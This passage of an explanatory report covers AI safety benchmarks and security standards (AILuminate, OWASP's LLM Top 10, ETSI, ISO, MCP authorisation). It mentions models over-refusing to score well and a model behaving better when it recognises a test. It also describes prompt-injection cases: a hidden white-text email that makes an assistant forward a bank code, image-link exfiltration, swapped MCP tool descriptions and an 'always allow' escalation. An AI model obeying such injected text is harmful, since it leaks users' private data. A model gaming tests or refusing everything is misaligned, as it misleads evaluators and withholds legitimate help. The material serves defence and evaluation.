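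A fixed list of attacks will tend to understate what a patient user can achieve. In preliminary work that Ghosh and colleagues report, the company PRISM Eval used software that adapted its jailbreaks to the target model's responses. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one model also often failed on another.

Buyers cannot use the jailbreak results to choose a product, because MLCommons removed the systems' names, as it does while a benchmark is still in development. It planned a full version with public leaderboards for the first quarter of 2026, but still described the benchmark as a draft in mid-2026.

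MLCommons is at an earlier stage in its work on agents. It reported a meeting at which 34 organisations considered what evidence a manager would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund (MLCommons, 2025). It argues that existing agent benchmarks do not support such decisions, and that trustworthy coverage would require testing across thousands of tasks.

MLCommons has proposed a "maturity ladder", on which an agent must meet further principles at each level. An agent might, for example, have been shown to work under usual circumstances but not to resist attackers. MLCommons (2026) released version 0.1 in February 2026 to collect comments on the principles. The ladder does not yet provide grades for agents comparable to those AILuminate publishes for chatbots.

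### How far a grade can be trusted

Judge error is the largest source of uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues observed. They argue that much of it cancels out when MLCommons calculates the ratio, because it also affects the reference system. Some of the error does cancel out, but wrongly flagged responses also push the ratio towards one.

Suppose that Model A's true violation rate is 0.8%, the reference system's is 2%, and the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The measured rates become about 1.8% and 3%. The ratio of Model A's rate to the reference's rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so Model A falls from Very Good to Good. A model with no violations would score 1%, which is ten times the limit for Excellent, a limit that does not depend on the reference.

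Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a system's margin of error can span several grades. They propose clearer instructions for the human raters, more ratings per answer and better estimates of error. In the meantime, a buyer should give little weight to a one-grade difference between two models.

The team wrote its rules in American English, based on US cultural norms, without a public comment period. A French version followed in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). A Chinese test is available as a development version with anonymous results, and a Hindi test is still in preparation.

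Translation alone would miss local forms of abuse, so MLCommons had Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, write 1,000 Hindi prompts in each of two categories with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists. This approach is slow but more likely to find the insults and threats that people in India use.

Each AILuminate test consists of one prompt and one answer, so the benchmark does not cover a user who spends an hour steering a conversation towards self-harm. The prompts are also artificial, partly because real ones would expose private conversations. In a checklist of possible faults attached to their paper, Ghosh and colleagues record that MLCommons had not compared its prompts with those a deployed product receives. A violation rate on the benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in any particular service. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*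 (2025) has since applied BenchRisk, a method for scoring such faults, to AILuminate and its predecessor.

**Excessive refusal.** A useless model that refused every request would commit no violations and could earn an Excellent rating. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a rival index on 1 December 2026 that avoids this problem by including harmless requests on the same subjects. Its score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

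Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 LLMs on eight safety benchmarks and found that strictness in refusing, truthfulness and contextual harm explained most of the differences between models. A test without harmless requests cannot distinguish a model that recognises danger from one that is strict about everything.

A developer could improve its grade by training a model to refuse the benchmark's topics. MLCommons forbids this and can impose a permanent ban. It also keeps some prompts in reserve to rotate into the official set. A model that did well on the old prompts and badly on the new ones would arouse suspicion.

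MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret, but it tested Claude and GPT-4o through their developers' own interfaces, so the prompts passed through those companies' computers. A developer that kept them could train on them. MLCommons relies partly on periodic declarations from developers to enforce its rules. Secrecy also limits outside checks. Anyone can obtain the software that runs the tests, but they cannot reproduce a grade without the official prompts and the judges. Secrecy would not stop a model from recognising that it was being tested and behaving better than usual.

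Another rule requires the system a developer advertises to match the one MLCommons tested, including its safety features and standing instructions. Outsiders may be able to help enforce this, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that their statistical method can detect when a company has changed the model behind an interface.

All 15 systems on the English results page date from 2024. Their developers had replaced them several times by December 2026, so the page is now mainly a historical record. Other testers have covered newer systems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* included GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. In its test of safeguards against help with chemical weapons, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

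MLCommons has tested many more than the 15 systems, with 109 in total across its safety and security benchmarks. It also requires developers to label results from retired versions as obsolete. Its larger effort to keep results current is the Global Assurance Program, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The program would let developers run private benchmarks before each release, first for practice and then for an official result. This suits the pace of releases much better than an occasional public table, provided developers also publish poor results.

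Developers can already keep their systems out of the published results. The French results page names systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met the conditions for inclusion but were left out. MLCommons explains that their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results. The published grades may therefore make the market look better than it is, because providers that expect poor results have the most reason to withdraw.

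### The move to ISO and IEC

AILuminate is one consortium's test, while the ISO/IEC 42119 series is meant to give all AI testers a common method, whichever benchmark they use. Part 8 is the closest to AILuminate in subject because it covers generative systems that take text and return text.

Singapore proposed Part 8. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, by the government agency EnterpriseSG, calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. EnterpriseSG and IMDA hosted the April 2026 meeting at which SC 42 was due to discuss it. MLCommons is also helping to write it. The institutions behind AILuminate therefore have considerable influence over the formal method, though the national bodies in SC 42 must agree to the text.

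| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Testing techniques over an AI system's life | Had reached the publication stage by November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Ways to verify and validate AI systems | Had reached the publication stage by November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail | ISO lists it among the existing standards on which Part 8 builds |
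| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality, including safety, of text-to-text generative systems | Registered project with a working-group draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO/IEC 26200 | Evaluation of LLMs | Separate proposal |

ISO describes Part 7 as existing, but it may not have passed every ballot, because committees often build on each other's drafts. The Part 8 project started on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, an entry from DIN, the German standards body. Its working group combines members of SC 42 with members of SC 7, the committee for software and systems engineering. Part 8 will be a Technical Specification, one of ISO and IEC's faster types of document.

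According to ISO, Part 8 will cover definitions, assessment methods such as red teaming, the interpretation of results, and good practice in documenting them. These subjects closely match AILuminate's weaknesses. For instance, if the final text required testers to report how often their judges were wrong, readers could see whether a difference between two models was larger than the judges' error.

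Parts 2 and 3 already cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, but these citations do not require anyone to use AILuminate. MLCommons argues that references to open benchmarks let a start-up use the same tests as a large company without paying licence fees. This argument applies to the public software and practice prompts, but less strongly to an official grade, which depends on confidential prompts.

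### A test method is not a pass mark

The standard's requirements apply to how a model is tested, so two laboratories testing different models can both meet it even if one finds a violation rate of 0.1% and the other finds 10%. Whether either model should go on sale is a separate decision.

ISO's summary of Part 8 does not indicate a maximum violation rate. Part 7 covers how to conduct red teaming, and ISO/IEC 26200 is a proposal without agreed text, so it cannot bind anyone. AILuminate comes closer to setting a maximum because it grades results and has a fixed limit of 0.1%. But MLCommons calls that limit an ideal goal, and a system graded Poor can stay on the market.

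A buyer can require a minimum grade by writing "at least Good" into a contract. The contract would need to name the version of the benchmark, because the reference system changes, and the hazards that matter for the product. MLCommons plans a simple risk label for buyers. The label would make such contracts easier to write, but it could hide the margin of error that should make buyers cautious about small differences.

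MLCommons says that companies can also use the resilience gap in the risk assessment that clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It is helping to write ISO/IEC 42003, which will guide companies in applying ISO/IEC 42001. If a developer commits in its own criteria to a particular AILuminate grade, an auditor can check the result against that commitment. The developer could then no longer meet its target by choosing easy prompts, though it could still set a low grade as the target.

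FAR.AI, a private research organisation, has gone further than ISO. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured how much it would cost to jailbreak four frontier models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. FAR.AI also published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", which consists entirely of defences that developers already use in their products. Because its competitors already meet this standard, a developer would find it hard to argue that doing so is impossible.

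A single pass mark for all LLMs would be harder to justify. A children's homework assistant should refuse sexual content that an adult fiction service may reasonably allow, which is why AILuminate makes that category optional. The case for a common limit is much stronger for nerve gas instructions, since no ordinary product needs to provide them.

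## OWASP's list of LLM security risks: guidance against prompt injection

AILuminate's prompts imitate users who want something harmful, but in a prompt injection the user may only want a summary of their email, and the attack arrives in one of the messages. None of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions prompt injection. The best-known guidance on it comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose contributors publish free advice on writing secure software. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main security risks in products built on language models and suggests remedies for each.

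### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP released the first edition of the list in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026 and credits hundreds of security experts with developing it. The list offers advice and sets no pass mark for products.

Earlier editions were based on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents involving LLMs from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

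| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text that the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The product reveals private data, passwords or trade secrets |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, data set or software component from outside has a flaw or a hidden change |
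| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | An attacker corrupts the training data or the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | An attacker runs up huge computing bills, or copies the model through mass queries |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The model states something false, and a person or program acts on it |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A user extracts instructions or tool descriptions that the developer meant to hide |
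| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | An attacker exploits the database from which the product retrieves text |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

Prompt injection is one of the two entries on which the vote and the incident data differed most informatively. Practitioners ranked it first, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which companies fight injection so hard that few clean attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, or if victims never traced a leak back to a hidden instruction. Vulnerability databases also mostly record flaws in particular products, so they are poorly suited to recording a weakness common to all language models. Prompt injection's first place therefore rests on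 expert judgement, which the incident data neither confirm nor refute.

Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. That data moved misinformation up two places, despite carrying only a quarter of the weight.

OWASP's sponsors include F5 and WitnessAI, which sell security products and benefit when customers worry about the risks on the list. The incident data are a partial check on that interest. In a September release, OWASP (2026) cites more than 10,000 downloads in 48 hours as evidence of the list's effect. But nobody appears to have compared attacks on companies that follow the advice with attacks on companies that ignore it.

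### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Older software has a good solution to a similar problem. When a website looks up a customer by name, a well-written program sends the database the command and the name separately. The database fixes the structure of the command first, so it treats any code an attacker types into the name field as a name and does not run it.

Cyron Intel's *The OWASP LLM Top 10, Explained* points out that a language model has no boundary between instructions and data. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the developer's instructions more weight than text from a web page. This helps, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them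 from examples. An attacker can try to overcome that tendency with wording the examples did not cover. OWASP's 2025 edition, quoted in PIDSec's *OWASP LLM01:2025*, says it is unclear whether any fool-proof method of preventing prompt injection exists.

Users also often want an assistant to act on what it reads. A tenant might ask it to do whatever the landlord requests in an email. Those requests are then legitimate instructions, and an assistant that ignored all instructions in emails could not do the task. The assistant has to judge whose wishes an instruction expresses and whether the user would agree to it, and an attacker can imitate the cues it uses to decide.

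OWASP defines "prompt injection" more broadly than most of the examples here suggest. Its definition includes anything users type themselves that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, so it overlaps with jailbreaks. The 2026 edition adds instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and instructions that an assistant saves to its memory, where they can affect every later session. Each new data source, including those an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (a connection standard for AI agents), gives attackers another place to hide instructions.

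### An email assistant under attack

Suppose Maya's assistant can read her whole mailbox and send and delete messages. She asks it to summarise today's unread mail. One message looks like a delivery notice but contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find a security code from her bank and forward it to an outside address. The assistant has to read the message to summarise it, and it treats the hidden instruction as part of its task. It searches the mailbox and sends the code. Maya sees an accurate summary and doesn't notice that the code was sent.

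The most obvious defence is a filter, a second program, often another model, that checks each message for signs of an injection before the assistant reads it and removes or blocks any it finds. The filter will catch familiar attacks, but attackers will then try unfamiliar ones. It does not limit what the assistant can do once a message gets past it.

Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access that its task requires. SC Media's summary of OWASP's 2025 guidance describes narrow access tokens and ordinary program code placed between the model and the services it uses. To summarise today's unread mail, Maya's assistant needs only to read those messages. With access limited to that, the attack would fail even if the assistant obeyed the hidden text, because it could not open yesterday's message from the bank or send anything.

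Even without a "send" button, the assistant can still leak Maya's mail. It could write a summary containing a link to an image on the attacker's server, with private text from her mail in the link's address. If Maya's email program loads images automatically, it sends that text to the server. OWASP's 2026 edition covers this risk under improper output handling. An email program that never loads outside images in summaries prevents this leak, whatever the model writes.

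Maya probably bought the assistant to answer email as well as read it, so she may not accept a version that can't send. The usual compromise is human approval, in which the program shows her the recipient and text of each message the assistant drafts before sending it. This stops the theft if she reads what she approves. Somebody who confirms fifty routine replies a day will soon stop reading them, so approval works better for rare and serious actions, such as writing to a new address or deleting a folder. The program should also display the actual message, because an assistant influenced by an attacker might describe it falsely.

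Isolation keeps the model that reads untrusted text from taking actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can refuse to send mailbox contents to an address that a stranger supplied. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, a modest drop from the 84% that an undefended system completed. The design is less suited to the tenant's request, because the right plan depends on what the landlord's email contains.

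Neither least privilege nor isolation protects the summary. A hidden sentence could still make the reading model report that a supplier has a new bank account, and Maya might pay the wrong person.

### Measured success rates and repeated attempts

Anthropic tested its browser agent against 123 attack cases before a limited release in August 2025. Its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reports that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one successful attack on the earlier version, an email disguised as a security notice led the agent to delete the user's messages without asking for confirmation.

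As with AILuminate's jailbreak test, a fixed set of attacks can understate the danger. Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a filter works unless the testers knew about the filter and tried to get round it.

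Even a low success rate becomes a serious problem when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each prompt injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A filter that halves the chance per attempt to 0.5% lowers the figure for 100 attempts to 39%, but the attacker can get back to 63% by making 200 attempts.

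Independence means that every attempt has the same 1% chance, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Real attempts often aren't independent. If the model reliably resists one message, sending it 100 times achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, and a provider that suspends suspicious accounts makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much repeated attempts help an attacker. On the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of strong injection attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases when the attacker had 10 tries and in 63.0% when the attacker had 100. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, these figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The most likely reason they were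 lower is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts at those add little. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5, and the rates for newer models will differ.

An attacker who doesn't care whom they rob doesn't need the outcomes of separate attempts to be independent. Email is commonly used to send the same message to many recipients. If an attacker emails 10,000 assistants once each, and each has a 1% chance of obeying, the expected number of successes is 100, even if the outcomes are correlated.

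### Four other security documents

OWASP's list identifies risks for developers to consider, but a customer who wants proof of security needs a document with requirements that someone can check. Two of four other prominent documents contain such requirements.

The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry consortium with more than 40 partners, according to AI Era's *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026*. The coalition's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* covers data poisoning, training security and the records suppliers should keep. It is useful to engineers deciding what to do, but it is guidance, and a company's claim to follow it is a self-declaration.

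ETSI, a European standards organisation, has gone furthest towards checkable rules. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models. The standard grew out of a voluntary UK government code. The government also commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which gives practical examples for that code. ETSI draws on OWASP's work too, citing the OWASP AI Exchange, a longer online guide, under ten of the 13 principles.

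The wording of the ETSI standard matters to an auditor because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers and operators "shall" limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires, and "shall" assess the risk of those permissions. Maya's email provider would breach this rule if its summarising tool could delete messages. Developers "should" build in the capability for human oversight and use independent security testers, so a company can do neither and still conform. Operators must keep logs of what the system and its users do, but only "should" analyse them.

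ETSI also requires that systems be designed to withstand adversarial attacks. No current model withstands all of them, and ETSI doesn't specify an acceptable success rate for attacks, so an auditor would have to decide how much resistance is enough. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard.

ISO/IEC 27090, begun in 2022, covers similar threats without imposing requirements. The consultancy IsecT, which maintains a guide to security standards, says in *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) that the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. IsecT criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks from outside and largely leaving out accidents and dishonest employees.

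The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) produced AI-STR-03, a standard for the LLM supply chain. Chen and Feng (2024) report that the Chinese companies Ant, Tencent and Baidu worked on it with the US companies Microsoft, Google and Meta. The standard addresses data leaks, tampering with models and suppliers that break the rules. WDTA began in Geneva in 2023 under what Chen and Feng call a United Nations framework, but its standards are voluntary and do not carry the force of UN rules. WDTA (2025) describes AI-STR-03 as part of a "certification suite" with pilot certifications in finance and healthcare, but does not name the companies or standards involved.

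| Document | Status | Type | Can anyone check conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI's supply-chain paper | Published | Guidance | No, there is nothing to certify |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards | Requirements and recommendations | Yes for permissions, records and hashes. Much harder for resistance to attack |
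| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published on 14 October 2026 | Guidance | No, though an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask whether a company considered it |
| WDTA AI-STR-03 | Published on 6 September 2024 | Requirements for suppliers | In principle, through WDTA's own certification, which was at the pilot stage in July 2025 |

ISO/IEC 27090 was published less than two months ago, according to the record of ISO/IEC (2026), so it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

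### Poisoning and theft of models

Most companies that use AI did not build the model. Oxford's cyber security capacity centre (GCSCC, 2026) found that organisations increasingly depend on outside models, open-source software and cloud services, which makes it hard to trace where a component came from or who is responsible for it. Attackers have taken advantage of this, and AI Era reports that at least 1,184 malicious add-ons appeared on the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw in January and February 2026.

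Tampering with a finished model is easier to address than poisoning of its training data. ETSI requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they share. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and altering even one number in the model changes it. A customer can download the model, calculate its hash and compare it with the published one without trusting an auditor. A match shows that the file is the one the developer released. But if someone poisoned the training data beforehand, the hash will still match even though the model is corrupt.

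ETSI relies mainly on records for training data, reasoning that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. It requires developers to document where the data came from and how they used it. If researchers later find that a website carried poisoned pages in May, a developer with good records can check whether it copied them. But ETSI only recommends recording the web address and the time of collection, and without them this check may be impossible. A developer could record "public web pages" as its source and argue that it had met the requirement.

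ETSI also requires companies to repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use. These tests may reveal poisoning that makes a model worse in general, but they are unlikely to catch a model that behaves normally until its input contains a secret phrase, because testers would have to guess the phrase.

The two main ways to steal a model are to break into the company's computers and copy the weights (the numbers that make up the model), or to send huge numbers of queries and train an imitation on the answers. ETSI requires "proportionate" protection for confidential weights. It also requires controls against attacks through a developer's programming interface, and gives limits on the rate of queries as an example. Rate limits slow down an imitator, but one with hundreds of accounts can spread the queries between them.

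OWASP gives model theft less prominence than it once did. The 2025 edition of its list dropped the separate entry for it, and the 2026 edition treats copying a model through mass queries as a form of unbounded consumption. This makes sense for the list's main readers, who build products on other companies' models and don't hold the weights. Developers of frontier models need stricter protections. RAND, the US research organisation, recommends encrypting weights during generation and storage and checking regularly that nobody has altered them. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless, but a running model normally needs its weights in readable form, so a developer also has to restrict which staff and programs can reach the machines.

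### Limiting damage and lowering frequency

OWASP's 2026 edition advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. This suggests sorting the defences by what an attacker could still gain if the model obeyed the attacker completely.

Least privilege still works when an attacker tries repeatedly. An assistant without permission to send email cannot send it, however many malicious messages it reads, provided the permission system itself has no flaw. Isolation, spending caps and a block on outside images work in the same way, as does a backup of the mailbox if the attacker's aim is to delete it. These measures limit damage because ordinary software enforces them, whatever the model has read.

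Filters and safety training make successful attacks less frequent, but they don't limit the damage a successful attack can do. The reduction is still useful, since a provider would rather investigate 10 thefts than 1,000, but an attacker can offset it with more attempts or better ones. Human approval limits damage only if the user reads each request. Otherwise, it too only makes successful attacks less frequent.

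The measures that limit damage are also easier to standardise. An auditor can compare a list of permissions with a list of functions in an afternoon and need not repeat the check until the product changes, whereas a filter's success rate needs testing again whenever attacks improve. In September 2026, OWASP accepted the donation of an Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's guidance to enforcing controls while an agent runs. Runtime controls are the right place to put requirements, but the standard is too new to have a record.

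Theft of weights is the exception because a provider can cancel a stolen password or restore a deleted mailbox but cannot recall a copied model. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards, so almost all the protection has to come before the theft. Under ETSI's "proportionate" wording, each developer decides how much protection is enough.

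## The Model Context Protocol: a connection standard for AI agents

OWASP advises developers to limit what an agent can access, and those limits have to apply where the agent connects to other software. Many agents now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for messages between AI applications and tools.

Without a shared protocol, a developer who wants an AI application to use a calendar has to write a connector for that pair. Connecting five applications to 20 tools takes 5 × 20 = 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, developers implement it once for each application and once for each tool, which takes 5 + 20 = 25 implementations. Adding a 21st tool then takes one more implementation instead of five more connectors.

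### One request, step by step

The Model Context Protocol specification defines three roles. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant. The client is a connector inside the host. The server is a program that offers tools and can run on the user's computer or on the internet.

Suppose Maya's assistant has a connection to her calendar company's server, and she asks whether she is free on Thursday.

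1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its inputs. One tool, "find_events", has the description "Lists the user's events on a given date".
3. The host passes the descriptions to the model along with Maya's question.
4. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs. It cannot contact the calendar itself, so it produces text asking the host to make the call.
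5. The host may ask Maya to approve the call. The client then sends it.
6. The server looks up the date and returns the result, a dentist's appointment at 10 a.m.
7. The host adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model answers Maya.

Leaving out some required fields, the message in step 5 looks like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_events",
            "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-10"}}}
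```

The model reads text from the server twice, first in the tool description and then in the result, and either can contain a prompt injection. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces several kinds of MCP vulnerability to a design in which the model treats this text as trusted and then writes the inputs for real actions.

### From Anthropic to the Agentic AI Foundation

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic announced that it was giving MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after major open-source software (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. OpenAI (2025) presented it as a neutral organisation that no single company would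 control.

The eight companies are also its Platinum members. The Stack reported that each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects. Each also has one seat on the technical committee, which reviews projects proposed for membership, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) put total membership at 247 organisations in August, including Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo.

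A separate group, the Core Maintainers, discusses and votes on proposed changes to the specification every two weeks under the Model Context Protocol governance rules. Anyone can draft a proposal, but it needs a sponsor. Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. The Model Context Protocol governance proposal named Justin Spahr-Summers and David Soria Parra as the two Lead Maintainers and gave them a veto over any decision, which no single objector has at ISO.

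This small group published five versions of MCP in under 21 months, while ISO's fastest track allows 18 months for one standard. The maintainers now plan two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, which developers use to build clients and servers. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure does not measure how many people use MCP. Padilla cites a count of more than 21,000 publicly reachable servers in May 2026, which excludes servers on laptops and inside company networks.

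### What the specification requires, recommends and leaves open

**Authorisation** determines what a program may do on a user's behalf. MCP uses OAuth for this, a standard that lets people connect one application to another without sharing a password. Maya logs in with her calendar company and approves the assistant's request. The assistant then receives a token, a digital pass that it presents with each call.

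The Model Context Protocol authorisation rules make this scheme optional, so a server can accept calls from anyone and still conform. A remote server that uses authorisation "should" follow the scheme, which contains some firm requirements. For example, the client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject tokens issued for a different one. A malicious server that obtained a token from Maya's assistant therefore could not use it to open her calendar.

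The rules on how much access clients request are weaker. Clients "should" request only the permissions they need. If a server does not specify which permissions a request needs, the client should ask for all those on the server's published list. Under the specification, this list is meant to be minimal, but if a developer lists every permission, clients will request them all by default.

The specification's language on **user consent** is strong but has little binding force. The overview states that hosts "must" obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the word is in lower case, and the same page gives it its formal meaning only in capitals. The page on tools uses a capitalised "SHOULD" to recommend that a person be able to refuse a call, and it mandates no particular way of asking. The first version made the same recommendation (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

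Hosts can therefore let one approval cover many later calls. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by the security company Ox Security. A malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another approval prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour of "always allow", and that the model's attempts to spot malicious content were not a security boundary.

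**Tool descriptions** "should be considered untrusted" unless they come from a trusted server, but each host decides which servers to trust. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that was also connected to WhatsApp. The server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use, which led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. A host could prevent this by storing the description the user approved and asking the user to approve it again if it changes.

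### Who is making the call?

A valid token does not show whose instructions an agent is following. If an instruction hidden in an email leads Maya's assistant to delete her appointments, the calendar server receives a valid token from the right application. It cannot detect that the request came from the email's sender rather than Maya.

In the July 2026 version, clients should include their name in each request. The client supplies this name itself, so it is useful in logs but does not prove identity. In its May guidance, the NSA warned that MCP did not define how to link a session to an identity, and that components could not exchange role-based permissions when they connected. For instance, there was no standard way to tell a calendar server that one agent may only read events while another may also delete them.

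Broad permissions make this gap more serious. The NSA cites a GitHub connection through which users gave tools access to all their code repositories. A malicious tool could copy code from a private repository into a public one. A token limited to one repository would have prevented this even if the model followed the attacker's instructions.

### Five versions of the authorisation rules

*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) and *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trace how MCP's authentication rules developed.

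| Version | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation framework |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 for remote connections |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for, and servers must check it |
| November 2025 | Published documents that identify clients become the preferred way to register them |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service sent a reply. Automatic registration of new clients, the older method, is on its way out |

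The July 2026 version also removed sessions. Previously, a server could recognise a continuing conversation by a session number, and an attacker who stole the number might take over the conversation. Each request now carries the information the server needs to process it. Akamai, which sells security products, says the new version eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that applications must now manage their own records of work in progress.

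For example, a travel server might issue a reference number for an unfinished booking, which the model sends back with the next call. If the developer numbers bookings in sequence and forgets to check who is making the request, one customer could open another's booking. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the new version moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers. The criticism is fair for the change to sessions, but the new check on login services strengthens the protocol's own security.

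### What scans of public servers found

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

Some open servers, such as one that provides weather forecasts, may not need a login. Most of the open servers the team examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one gave access to a company's customer relationship management system, with more than 5,000 internal records that included customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had intended the server for internal use but had left out authentication.

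The team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The team could test only servers that let new clients register automatically, so the 119 were not a random sample of the 2,428 that used OAuth. Automatic registration was flawed on 96.6% of the servers tested.

In July 2026, Padilla ran simulated attacks against 414 servers and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Some would let an outsider tamper with database queries or reach a server's private network. Of the 414 servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, about 70% lacked it, including servers that used a fixed token or key. The two studies found their servers in different ways, so the higher figure does not show that security got worse.

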